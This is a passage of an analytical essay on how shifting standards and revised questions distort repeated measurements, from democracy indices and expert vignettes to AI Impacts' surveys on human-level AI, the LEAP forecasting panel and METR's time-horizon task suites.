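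Little and Meng also consider the opposite explanation, that leaders have switched to subtle methods that objective measures miss. They answer that leaders who successfully undermine democracy should win more elections, and incumbents haven't been winning more. That is reasonable, but it depends on how popular governments are. If voters used to remove 30% of governments and now want to remove 40%, but manipulation saves a quarter of those, the observed rate is still 30%. Little and Meng acknowledge this possibility but know of no evidence for it.

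Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, several of whom run V-Dem, replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* by showing that the objective index produces strange results for individual countries. China gets a perfect score from 1982 to 2017, including the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Turkey's highest score is for 1980, when its army seized power. Little and Meng answer that they built the index to summarise global trends, not to rate countries. A constant error in China's level would indeed cancel out of a trend. The more serious problem is that several of the measures are insensitive. On one, a country gets the top score for its legislature as long as the largest party has less than 75% of the seats, so a democracy could deteriorate a great deal before that score changed.

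Knutsen and colleagues also looked for signs of growing pessimism in V-Dem's own data. Between 2012 and 2022, electoral democracy clearly declined in 32 countries and clearly improved in 11, while more than 100 showed no clear change. They argue that a shared bias should have lowered scores fairly evenly. This counts against the simplest version of the pessimism explanation, but a scale with only a few answers can make an even shift look uneven. If thresholds rise by 0.2, a country 0.1 above a threshold will probably lose a point, while one well above it will keep its rating.

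Another of their tests relies on experts being able to revise their old ratings. Those who had become harsher might decide that they had been too generous, but fewer than 1.4% of experts changed any rating in 2019 or later, and those who did were not systematically more negative. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an expert who hasn't noticed that her standards have changed has no reason to revise anything. If she leaves her 2010 ratings alone and applies stricter standards to 2022, she creates the false decline that worries Little and Meng.

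Other researchers compared experts with one another. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, by Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, looked for such a bias in 19 waves of surveys on American democracy by the research group Bright Line Watch and found no sign of it. In Bright Line Watch's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, experts who had completed ten or more waves were less pessimistic and more accurate than those who had completed one or two. That makes it less likely that the most committed participants lower the ratings, but it doesn't show whether the whole group's standards have shifted. As both papers note, neither study is a direct test.

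Knutsen and colleagues concede the central point that the model probably could not adjust if all of a country's experts became stricter together. Little and Meng admit in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that they have no direct test of bias either, so nobody in this dispute has measured whether standards changed.

A shared rise in standards can't easily explain a large fall in a few countries' democracy scores, because it would have lowered their neighbours' scores too. Little and Meng themselves accept that democracy has declined in Hungary and Venezuela. But a shared rise could explain much of a small fall in the world average. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues used observable facts to predict the scores in existing indices. They found a decline that started later and was milder than in some of the original indices.

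Little and Meng also describe a method that can allow for changing standards, which the political scientist Christopher Fariss applied to human rights in 2014. He argued that monitors had become better at finding abuses, so experts who relied on their reports gave harsher ratings for the same conduct. His model allows standards to change over time, but the analyst must first name some measures that have not been affected. The correction depends on choosing those measures well, as it does with anchor items.

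### Repeating vignettes over time

Vignettes could provide such a fixed measure, and they have an advantage over time that they lack between countries. Suppose a respondent imagines Jane as having m more influence than the authors intended, and judges herself more strictly than she judges Jane by an amount g. On a continuous scale, the distance by which she places herself above Jane in wave t is

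dₜ = μₜ − θ − m − g

where μₜ is her actual level and θ is the level the authors intended for Jane. If researchers compare her with someone in another country, any differences in m and g distort the result. If they compare her with herself in a later wave, m and g cancel:

d₂ − d₁ = μ₂ − μ₁

This correction works as long as m and g stay the same. A respondent can misread the vignette or judge herself unfairly, provided she makes the same mistakes both times. If each wave has new respondents, the average mistakes have to stay the same, which is still a weaker requirement than having no mistakes. Nobody has to translate the vignettes either.

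However, the mistakes can change over time. One of the original vignettes describes Imelda, who collects signatures for a petition. If online petitions have made signatures easier to collect and easier to ignore, people may now credit Imelda with less influence than they once did. As with anchor items, using several vignettes on different subjects helps, unless people's readings of them all shift in the same direction.

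For V-Dem, ratings of unchanged vignettes would test for shifting standards more directly than any test in the dispute so far. If experts have become harsher, their ratings of the same imaginary country should have fallen. The existing model isn't designed to detect such a change, because it gives each expert one set of thresholds for all years. The vignettes would also separate two explanations that Little and Meng group together, stricter standards and better information about real abuses. Of the two, only stricter standards would lower the ratings, because a vignette contains everything the expert knows about the imaginary country. V-Dem's vignettes began in 2016, however, so they can't show whether standards rose before then.

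King and colleagues suggest saving money by including vignettes in only some waves. That is sensible if standards differ mainly between kinds of people, because the model can estimate each group's thresholds from any wave that has vignettes. It is risky if standards change with events, because a sudden shift in standards during a wave without vignettes would look like a real change. At a minimum, the vignettes should appear in the first and last waves of any comparison. A survey that adds them in 2026 can track shifts from then on, but it can't recover the standards its respondents used in 2016.

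## Repeated expert surveys on human-level AI

Researchers have been asking AI experts for more than a decade when machines will match people at work. The longest series, by AI Impacts, began in 2016 without vignettes to show how respondents interpreted the question. But its organisers have kept the wording nearly constant and published the individual answers, so researchers can test several explanations for why its best-known forecast gave a date thirteen years earlier in 2023 than in 2022.

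### What the surveys asked

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a questionnaire in 2012 and 2013 to people who had attended conferences on the philosophy of AI or on artificial general intelligence (AGI), to members of a Greek AI association, and to the 100 most cited AI authors. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as being able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They avoided the phrase "human-level" because it tends to provoke resistance.

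That definition left some room for interpretation. One expert replied that they couldn't say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later wished they had specified whether "most" meant most kinds of profession or the professions that most people do. If machines could do 300 out of 500 professions, but those 300 employed only a fifth of all workers, the machines would meet the first standard but fall far short of the second.

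AI Impacts kept the name "high-level machine intelligence" but made the definition much stricter by changing its scope from most professions to every task. It asked about every occupation in a separate question.

| Survey | Respondents (response rate) | Tasks or professions in the main question | 50% date, main question | 50% date, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 (31%) | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 | Not asked |
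| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 (21%) | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 | 2136 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 (17%) | Same | 2060 | 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | Same | 2047 | 2116 |

The definition, the calculation and the respondents all changed between the 2013 and 2016 surveys, so the 21-year difference between their main dates doesn't show that experts became that much more pessimistic. The stricter definition alone should have made the date later. Müller and Bostrom's 2040 is the median answer, while the mean of the same answers is 2081, and AI Impacts used neither method. Answers also varied by group. The 72 people from the AGI conferences gave a median of 2040, but the medians of the other three groups were between 2048 and 2050.

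An older poll shows how much the choice of question can matter. At a 2006 conference, 41% of 123 people said machines would never simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 4% said there would never be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. Opinion may have shifted in the six years between the polls, but the 2006 question was also broader, since "every other aspect of human intelligence" can include abilities that no job requires.

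### Tasks and occupations

The 69-year gap between the dates for tasks and for occupations in the 2023 survey is much larger than any change between waves. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, with 1,714 people answering about tasks and 774 about occupations, so a difference between the two groups is unlikely to explain the gap. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes it.

They do note that the questions differed in more than their definitions. Before answering the occupations question, people gave dates for four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. Having just pictured such a job, they probably gave later dates than they otherwise would have. AI Impacts could test this by leaving out the preliminary questions for a random half of the group.

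Some respondents may also have misread the question as being about adoption, even though both versions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AI forecasts, describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Respondents could have read the question the same way while filling in a questionnaire that AI Impacts expected to take about 15 minutes (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). The word "occupation" might encourage this reading more than "task" does, because it suggests people losing jobs.

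The two series don't always move in the same direction. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for tasks moved one year earlier and the date for occupations moved 28 years later. Between 2022 and 2023, both moved earlier, by 13 and 48 years respectively. Most readers see only one series. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Of the seven that gave at least one of the two dates, six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both.

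Adamczewski treats the questions about tasks and occupations as two ways of asking the same thing and combines the answers with equal weight. His combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He argues that the public will remember a single result anyway, so the researchers should supply one that doesn't depend on which question a reader prefers. Combining the answers makes sense for summarising one survey but is less useful for tracking a trend, because it would hide disagreements such as the one between 2016 and 2022.

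### Asking for a year or a probability

AI Impacts also asked each question in two formats. In the *fixed-probabilities* format, respondents said how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event happening. In the *fixed-years* format, they gave the chance of it happening within a set number of years. Adamczewski lists the median answers from 2023.

| Question | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
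|---|---|---|
| Every task | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| Every occupation | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

The median respondent expected a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 20 years or within 40, depending on the format. After Grace and colleagues combined the answers within each format, the figures were 17 and 34 years. If AI Impacts had used only the fixed-years format in one wave and only the fixed-probabilities format in the next, the forecast would have changed by 17 years even if no one's opinion had changed.

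In both 2022 and 2023, a random half of the respondents got each question format, so the format affects the level of the forecast but can't explain the thirteen-year change. Grace and colleagues also compared the two waves within the fixed-probabilities format and found a statistically significant change. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

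The fixed-years format counts from the date of the survey, so "within 20 years" meant 2042 in one wave and 2043 in the next. A respondent who always gives a 50% chance within 40 years will push the forecast date back by one year every year. Asking about fixed calendar years as well would show whether respondents have a date in mind or just habitually give the same number of years.

### Turning the answers into one date

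To get a single date, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, showing how that person's estimated probability rises over time. They then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

Averaging the years directly would not work. In the fixed-probabilities format, a few people gave enormous numbers, so the mean time to a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

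Averaging probabilities limits the influence of those answers but can still mislead when opinion is divided. If three people put the chance of full automation by 2060 at 1%, 4% and 85%, the mean is 30% and the median is 4%. Adamczewski found roughly this kind of split in opinion on occupations, with many people giving probabilities near zero for 2080 and 2100 and many others near one. He prefers the median, but says he has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

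The choice of curve matters less. Grace and colleagues fitted each person's three answers with a curve that has two adjustable parameters, which usually can't pass through all three. In one case the fit turned a 90% chance into 99.98%. But when Adamczewski used curves that matched every answer exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed.

AI Impacts used the same method in both waves, so the method didn't cause the change between them, but it does affect how large the change looks. The 2023 average for tasks reached a 20% chance in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. A straight line between the last two points puts the chance by 2060 at about 56%, compared with 50% in the 2022 average. The true curve probably rises faster at first and then flattens, which would put the 2023 figure somewhat higher. Still, the thirteen-year change in the 50% date, from 2060 to 2047, corresponds to a much less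 dramatic change in probability.

The date for occupations is even more sensitive to small changes in probability. The average forecast put the probability at 20% by 2051, 50% by 2116 and 80% by 2843. A change of a few percentage points near the middle of such a flat curve can move the date by decades. The 48-year drop therefore doesn't show that experts changed their minds more about occupations than about tasks. Publishing the probabilities for a few fixed years, such as 2040 and 2060, would make changes between waves easier to interpret.

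### What changed between 2022 and 2023

With the format and the calculation ruled out, the possible causes are the sample, the questionnaire, the respondents' beliefs and their understanding of the definition.

The added publication venues explain little, as the first section showed. The share of respondents who finished the survey also rose, from 73% in 2022 to 95% in 2023, so different kinds of people may have reached the later questions. Some researchers also refuse to take part because they object to the questions. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus told Müller and Bostrom that even formulating such a questionnaire was biased. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined the 2023 survey after reading its questions. Such refusals can bias every wave, but they distort a trend only if their number or reasons change.

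AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) kept the definition of high-level machine intelligence but notes some changes to the order and flow of the questions. The General Social Survey's question about a spiritual force shows that order can affect answers, but AI Impacts did not test the new order with a split ballot, as it did for some deliberate wording changes in 2023. In one of those tests, half the respondents to a question on AI safety research saw the four original examples of such research, and the other half also saw a fifth about bias. The extra example made no difference, so Grace and colleagues combined the answers and compared them with earlier waves.

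Narrower questions provide some evidence about beliefs. The 2022 and 2023 surveys shared 32 identically worded questions about specific tasks, such as folding laundry or assembling Lego from instructions. Forecasts moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, with an average change of one year. Most of these tasks were forecast to be less than ten years away, too soon to expect a shift as large as the thirteen years for high-level machine intelligence. But the change was also smaller as a share of the remaining time, at roughly a tenth for a task ten years away, compared with about a third for high-level machine intelligence.

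One explanation is that experts mainly changed their minds about the hardest tasks, which determine when machines can do *every* task. Another is that they began to picture fewer of those tasks when they read the question. Forecasts for all four named occupations also moved earlier, and a term like "truck driver" is hard to reinterpret, so at least part of the thirteen-year change was probably a real change of opinion. The data can't show how large that part was, because nobody asked respondents what they thought "every task" included.

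Between the 2016 survey and the more recent ones, forecast dates moved later for 15 of 18 narrow tasks but earlier for the broader concept of high-level machine intelligence. Some of the shift to later dates may be automatic. If experts in 2016 expected something by 2021 and it hadn't happened by 2022, they had to give a later date, however optimistic they had become about AI in general.

No newer wave has resolved this question. Grace (2025) said in *FAQ*, a page on the surveys' methods, that AI Impacts had run another survey in 2024 and would publish the results soon. The April 2026 review of AI forecasts still used the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

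In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This finding doesn't continue the series from 2023, when 35% of AI Impacts' respondents chose slower progress, because AI Impacts had asked what rate of progress over five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Someone can think slower progress would be better and still oppose a policy to bring it about. The new finding also isn't a forecast of human-level AI.

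### A panel that predicts its own verdict

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 with a different design. The panel includes AI scientists, economists and other experts, along with *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. Members of the public answer some of the same questions.

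*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the first three waves, which covered AI progress in general, scientific discovery, and AI's adoption and social effects. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained their reasoning in writing. Those explanations help detect drift because later researchers can check what people had in mind when they gave a number.

In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, experts' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose by 0.20 points between the first and eighth waves. The average rose by 0.39 among superforecasters and 0.07 among the public. If everyone had simply started giving higher ratings to the same expected impact, the three averages should have risen by similar amounts. The differences are evidence against that explanation, though experts and superforecasters could have changed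 their standards while the public didn't.

Many of LEAP's questions concern figures that anyone can look up later, but such figures can also have measurement problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's set of problems. The experts had clearly underestimated progress on that set, but the test's problems change over time, so a later model could score lower on a harder set without being less capable.

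LEAP's own future panelists will decide the outcome of its questions about general progress. For its question on AGI, respondents estimate the chance that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year in which this would happen. To qualify, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th percentile of human professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A footnote in the same article sets a higher standard, describing AGI as exceeding *top* human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.

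In LEAP, the median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a median year of 2050. Someone who gave exactly those answers would put the chance by 2050 at 0.8 × 50% = 40%, and would reach 50% overall when the conditional chance was 62.5%. Since the experts' conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, this would happen in about 2057 or 2058. That is later than AI Impacts' date of 2047, even though AI Impacts' target was harder because it included physical work. The later date may not reflect growing pessimism, because the surveys had different respondents and calculations, and LEAP asked about a majority verdict.

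For LEAP's scenario question, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. They then forecast what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objected that a forecast of how many people will choose a scenario is not the probability that it will happen.

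The objection is correct. Let p be the probability a panelist gives to rapid progress. Let h be the share of panelists she expects to choose "rapid" if it does happen, and f the share she expects to choose it if it doesn't. The share she should forecast is

s = p × h + (1 − p) × f

If she thinks p is 10%, h is 90% and f is 15%, her forecast is 9% + 13.5% = 22.5%. Another panelist might think p is 30%, h is 60% and f is 7%, which gives 18% + 4.9% = 22.9%. Both would report about 23%, although the second panelist thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as the first does.

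The institute's revised report says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that the state of AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. This describes the answers accurately, but the question still depends on the standards of people in 2030. If panelists expect their future selves to be harder to impress, h and f will fall. Suppose that in a later wave the first panelist raises p to 15% but lowers h to 80% and f to 5%. Even though she now considers rapid progress more likely, her forecast falls from 22.5% to about 16%.

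The available choices also matter. A comment on titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argued that even the slow scenario was too fast to serve as a baseline. Because panelists choose the best match, a future with much less progress than the slow scenario would still count as slow. A defender replied that LEAP hadn't designed the question to capture extreme possibilities. That limit is fair, but it means a very sceptical expert and a mildly sceptical one can give the same answer.

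A panel vote is still worth using because no official statistic will show whether progress was "rapid", and a vote at least gives forecasters a definite result to predict. The organisers could make the question more informative by asking panelists in every wave which scenario best matches AI today. They could also ask them each time to judge the same description of AI in an imaginary year. If judgements of that description changed over time, the panel's standards would have changed.

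### A better design for the next wave

A future survey could keep AI Impacts' long series and also measure changes in how people understand the question.

A random half of the respondents to the question on tasks should get the existing wording unchanged. Most of the rest could get a revised definition, such as one limited to non-physical work, and a small third group could get Müller and Bostrom's definition, since they suggested repeating their questionnaire. Comparing the groups would show how much answers differ between the definitions today, but not how much they would have differed in 2013.

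The 2023 sample was large enough to split usefully between two wordings. Of the 1,714 people who answered about tasks, about 860 got the fixed-probabilities format, so about 430 of them would see each wording. The median answer in that group was 20 years, and 15% of the answers were 50 years or more. If the logarithms of the answers follow a normal distribution with that spread, the difference between the two wordings would have a 95% margin of error of about 13%, or two and a half years on a median of 20. The comparison would clearly show an effect as large as the one from the answer format, but not an effect of one year.

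The narrow tasks can serve as anchors because they show whether experts have become more optimistic about things with a clear meaning, but they can't be used to convert a forecast under one definition into a forecast under another. AI Impacts has made small edits to some task descriptions to keep them accurate, and each edit should have its own split ballot or at least a version number. Tasks that machines have already accomplished can no longer anchor a forecast, but they are still worth asking about, because a respondent who says that such a task hasn't been achieved is probably using a stricter standard than the researchers.

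Respondents would read vignettes describing hypothetical AI systems and judge whether each system counts as high-level machine intelligence. The survey defines that term in writing, so most of these questions have a correct answer, unlike those in vignettes about political influence.

| Hypothetical system | Correct answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Does all desk work better and more cheaply than people, but no physical work | No | "Every task" means desk work |
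| Does every task better than people, at ten times the cost | No | Cost doesn't matter |
| Does every task better and more cheaply, but few firms use it | Yes | Adoption is required |
| Does every task better and more cheaply, but courts won't accept it as a juror | Yes | Purely human advantages count |

The share of wrong answers in each wave would show how much drift could affect the forecast. Suppose people who accept the desk-work system give an average date of 2035, and everyone else gives 2070. If 20% of respondents accept it in one wave, the overall average is 2063. If 50% accept it in the next, the average is 2052.5. The forecast is now more than ten years earlier, although neither group has changed its date. An analyst who knew the shares could hold them at 20% and 80% and calculate how much of the change remained.

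This correction assumes that people who adopt the looser reading resemble those who already had it. The vignettes should come after the forecast, because putting them first would make people read the definition more carefully. That might improve the answers, but they would no longer be comparable with those from earlier surveys.

A final question could ask respondents what they had in mind when they gave their date. They could tick kinds of work from a list, including physical work, care and scientific research, and name the task they thought would take machines longest. AI Impacts already interviews volunteers before the survey, asking them to think aloud while answering and explain what they take the questions to mean, and uses the interviews to improve the questions. Repeating these interviews in every wave, with the same script, would also show whether the common interpretations were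 changing.

AI Impacts has already used randomized wordings, randomized formats and repeated tasks in its surveys. The vignettes and the follow-up question are proposals that have not been tested in the form described here. They would lengthen the questionnaire, and checking how respondents read a definition might annoy them. A pilot could measure both problems before a full wave. AI Impacts ran a pilot in 2023 to see how payment affected the response rate, offering it to 1,003 researchers and not to another 1,003.

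## METR's time horizon: one trend across revised task suites

AI Impacts can ask about "every task" in the same words for decades, but a test eventually saturates as machines improve. Its makers then have to write harder tasks, and somebody has to decide whether the new scores belong on the old chart. METR, whose figures the LEAP panel tried to forecast, hoped to avoid this problem by using the time a skilled person needs to do the work, a unit that isn't tied to any particular set of tasks.

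### Human time as a unit

A model's *50% time horizon* is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with a suite of 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are tasks that take a person seconds, such as picking the shell script from a list of four files. Another 97, mostly software problems, take between a minute and about 30 hours, and the last seven are research engineering problems that take about eight hours each.

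METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of 1, 2 and 4 hours give 2 hours. It then runs each model several times on every task and fits a logistic curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(log h − log t)])

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 2 hours and β = 0.6, the model has a 70% chance of success on a 30-minute task, 50% on a 2-hour task and 30% on an 8-hour task. Its 80% horizon is about 12 minutes.

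The horizon measures task length by how long people take, and AI agents usually finish the same tasks several times faster. A model with a 2-hour horizon does not have an even chance of success on every 2-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

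Kwa and colleagues wanted a measure that could compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and o1, a range no single benchmark could cover without saturating. Task length also matched what agents seemed to find hard. According to METR's summary of the same name (2025), agents struggled more with stringing actions together than with single steps.

In principle, the unit also lets analysts compare suites that share no tasks, which ordinary test scores don't allow. METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, not on the test-takers' answers. If an hour of human work is equally hard for AI in every suite, a model should have the same horizon on all of them, without any need to link the suites.

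### From version 1.0 to version 1.1

In January 2026 METR replaced the original suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which allows a direct check of that idea. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, for a new total of 228. Of the changed tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new human completion time and 13 got both. METR mostly changed or removed tasks that had confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. About 102 tasks were unchanged, which is a large set of anchor items by PISA's standards.

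METR also had *anchor models*, meaning models that it ran on both versions. Unlike pupils, a model such as the GPT-4 of March 2023 doesn't change between tests. But METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models for which it had old values. Some of the rest were no longer available, some needed major changes to the software that runs them, and others had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend.

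METR changed its testing software at the same time, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Changing tasks and software together could have left it unable to separate the two effects, as NAEP was in 1986. METR avoided this by testing some models on all four combinations of old and new tasks and software. These are the horizons for OpenAI's o3, in minutes.

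| | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 | 78 |
| New tasks | 116 | 119 |

Switching from Vivaria to the new software lowered o3's horizon by 17% on the old tasks but made almost no difference on the new ones. The new tasks raised o3's horizon under both. Two of the five models METR compared on the old tasks, o3 and GPT-4o, scored significantly better under Vivaria. METR concluded that the changes in horizons came mainly from the tasks and from random variation between runs.

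The revision steepened the recent trend but not the long-run one. Since 2019, the frontier horizon had doubled every 196 days on both versions. Since 2023, it had doubled every 165 days on version 1.0 and every 131 days on version 1.1. METR attributes the difference to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks. It judged the better suite "worth this slight change in the quantity being estimated".

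METR notes that the new estimate of 131 days lies within the old estimate's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. This is weak reassurance, as METR partly acknowledges, because the interval describes how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share many tasks, so their estimates should agree more closely than that.

### A scale that stretched

METR's table gives both values for seven models. The last column shows the result an analyst would get by joining the versions with a proportional splice that makes their averages match.

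| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change | Old value after splice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% | 83 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | 90 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | 133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | 278 |

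Base-2 logarithms suit a trend measured in doublings because one unit is one doubling. The average of the seven logarithms fell by only 0.06, so the splice multiplies every value by 0.96. The spliced value for the later GPT-4 differs from the new value by more than a factor of two, and the spliced value for GPT-5 is 133 minutes instead of 214. An analyst who checked only the average would miss these differences and conclude that the two versions agree.

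A least-squares line through the seven pairs gives

log₂(new) = 1.26 × log₂(old) − 1.53

The two scales agree at about 58 minutes. The new version gives shorter horizons below that point and longer ones above it. Two models that were one doubling apart on the old version are 1.26 doublings apart on the new one, so progress between them looks 26% faster. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.26 gives 131 days, the new figure. METR used slightly different sets of models for the two trends, so a match this close is partly luck, but a stretch of this size is enough to explain the change.

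The evidence for a steady stretch is weaker than the fitted line makes it look. If the seven models were independent, the slope would have a 95% confidence interval of 1.08 to 1.45, but they all took the same tests, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. The slope also depends mostly on the two GPT-4 models, whose horizons fell by about half. For the other five, the slope is 1.03, and their horizons simply rose by about 23% on average. The scale may have stretched evenly, or something may have changed only for weaker models, but a single conversion factor fails in both cases.

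### Why the long trend didn't move

METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so its long trend combines their old values with new values for later models. In an invented example, the frontier stands at 0, 3, 6 and 9 doublings in 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2025, a rise of 1.5 doublings a year. If the first two values stay the same, the third falls by 0.9 and the fourth rises by 0.3, the series becomes 0, 3, 5.1 and 9.3. These adjustments are close to the average changes for the GPT-4 models and the five newer models, respectively.

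After the revision, a least-squares line through all four points still rises by exactly 1.5 doublings a year, but the series now bends. The last two points are 4.2 doublings apart instead of 3, so the doubling time between 2023 and 2025 has fallen from 8 months to 5.7. METR saw a sign of similar bending in its own data, where the combined points fit a straight line slightly less well than the old ones did.

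It would be reckless for METR to convert the three early values by extending the seven-model line to models that manage only a few seconds of work. All 73 new tasks came from the group that takes people at least a minute, and the suite still has 66 tasks that take seconds, so the weakest models' horizons may barely have changed. It would be safer to mark the join between versions on the chart and give a separate doubling time for the period each version covers.

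### A forecast that moved with the suite

The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of advanced AI, considers METR's trend the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (April 2026) brought forward their dates for an "automated coder". They define this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

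They list the switch to version 1.1 as their first reason. They also added newly tested models and shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland), partly because the new version's trend was faster. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder needs, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

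They don't say how much each change contributed, but a simple extrapolation gives an idea of the possible effect. Going from a horizon of one hour to one working year, about 2,000 hours, takes 11 doublings. At 5.5 months each, that is 60 months. Dividing the doubling time by 1.26 gives about 4.4 months, which shortens the total to 48 months. A stretch the size of January's could therefore bring such a forecast forward by a year without any change in the AI systems.

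Kokotajlo and colleagues could reasonably reply that version 1.1 has twice as many long tasks, so the old doubling time may have been the worse estimate, and that correcting a bad estimate is a sound reason to change a forecast. Recent progress had also sped up on the old suite, where the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found a clear acceleration in several other measures around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, though it warns that this may not extend to work that is hard to check. Still, readers would interpret the new dates differently if they knew how much of the change came from new models and how much from the revised suite. Kokotajlo and colleagues could separate the two by rerunning the previous forecast with only the suite changed.

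The choice of curve is another source of uncertainty. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four statistical models to the version 1.1 data. The models fit about equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but very different forecasts.

### When version 1.1 ran out of hard tasks

By March 2026 the new suite was itself close to saturation. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 131 days, that interval covers nearly 16 months of progress. In May METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

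The choice of curve matters more when the best models fail so few tasks. In a March 2026 analysis, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks had made the logistic curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The same month, METR corrected a fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by a larger proportion than those of most older models, so rescaling every horizon by a single factor couldn't undo this change either.

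Reasonable alternative curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and can double their 80% horizons. The choice of curve could therefore decide whether the LEAP panel's forecast of the 80% horizon comes true.

METR introduced harder tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or 110 days, is shorter than January's 131 days, but the difference does not by itself show a further acceleration. These doubling times depend on the starting date as well as on the suite and the models, and version 1.1 already gave 89 days when the trend was started in 2024.

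Plotting a 27-hour result from one suite on the same chart as a 12-hour result from another assumes that human time means the same thing on both. To check this, METR needs anchor models with intermediate scores on both suites. These become scarce as tasks get harder, because old models fail almost all the new tasks and new models pass almost all the old ones.

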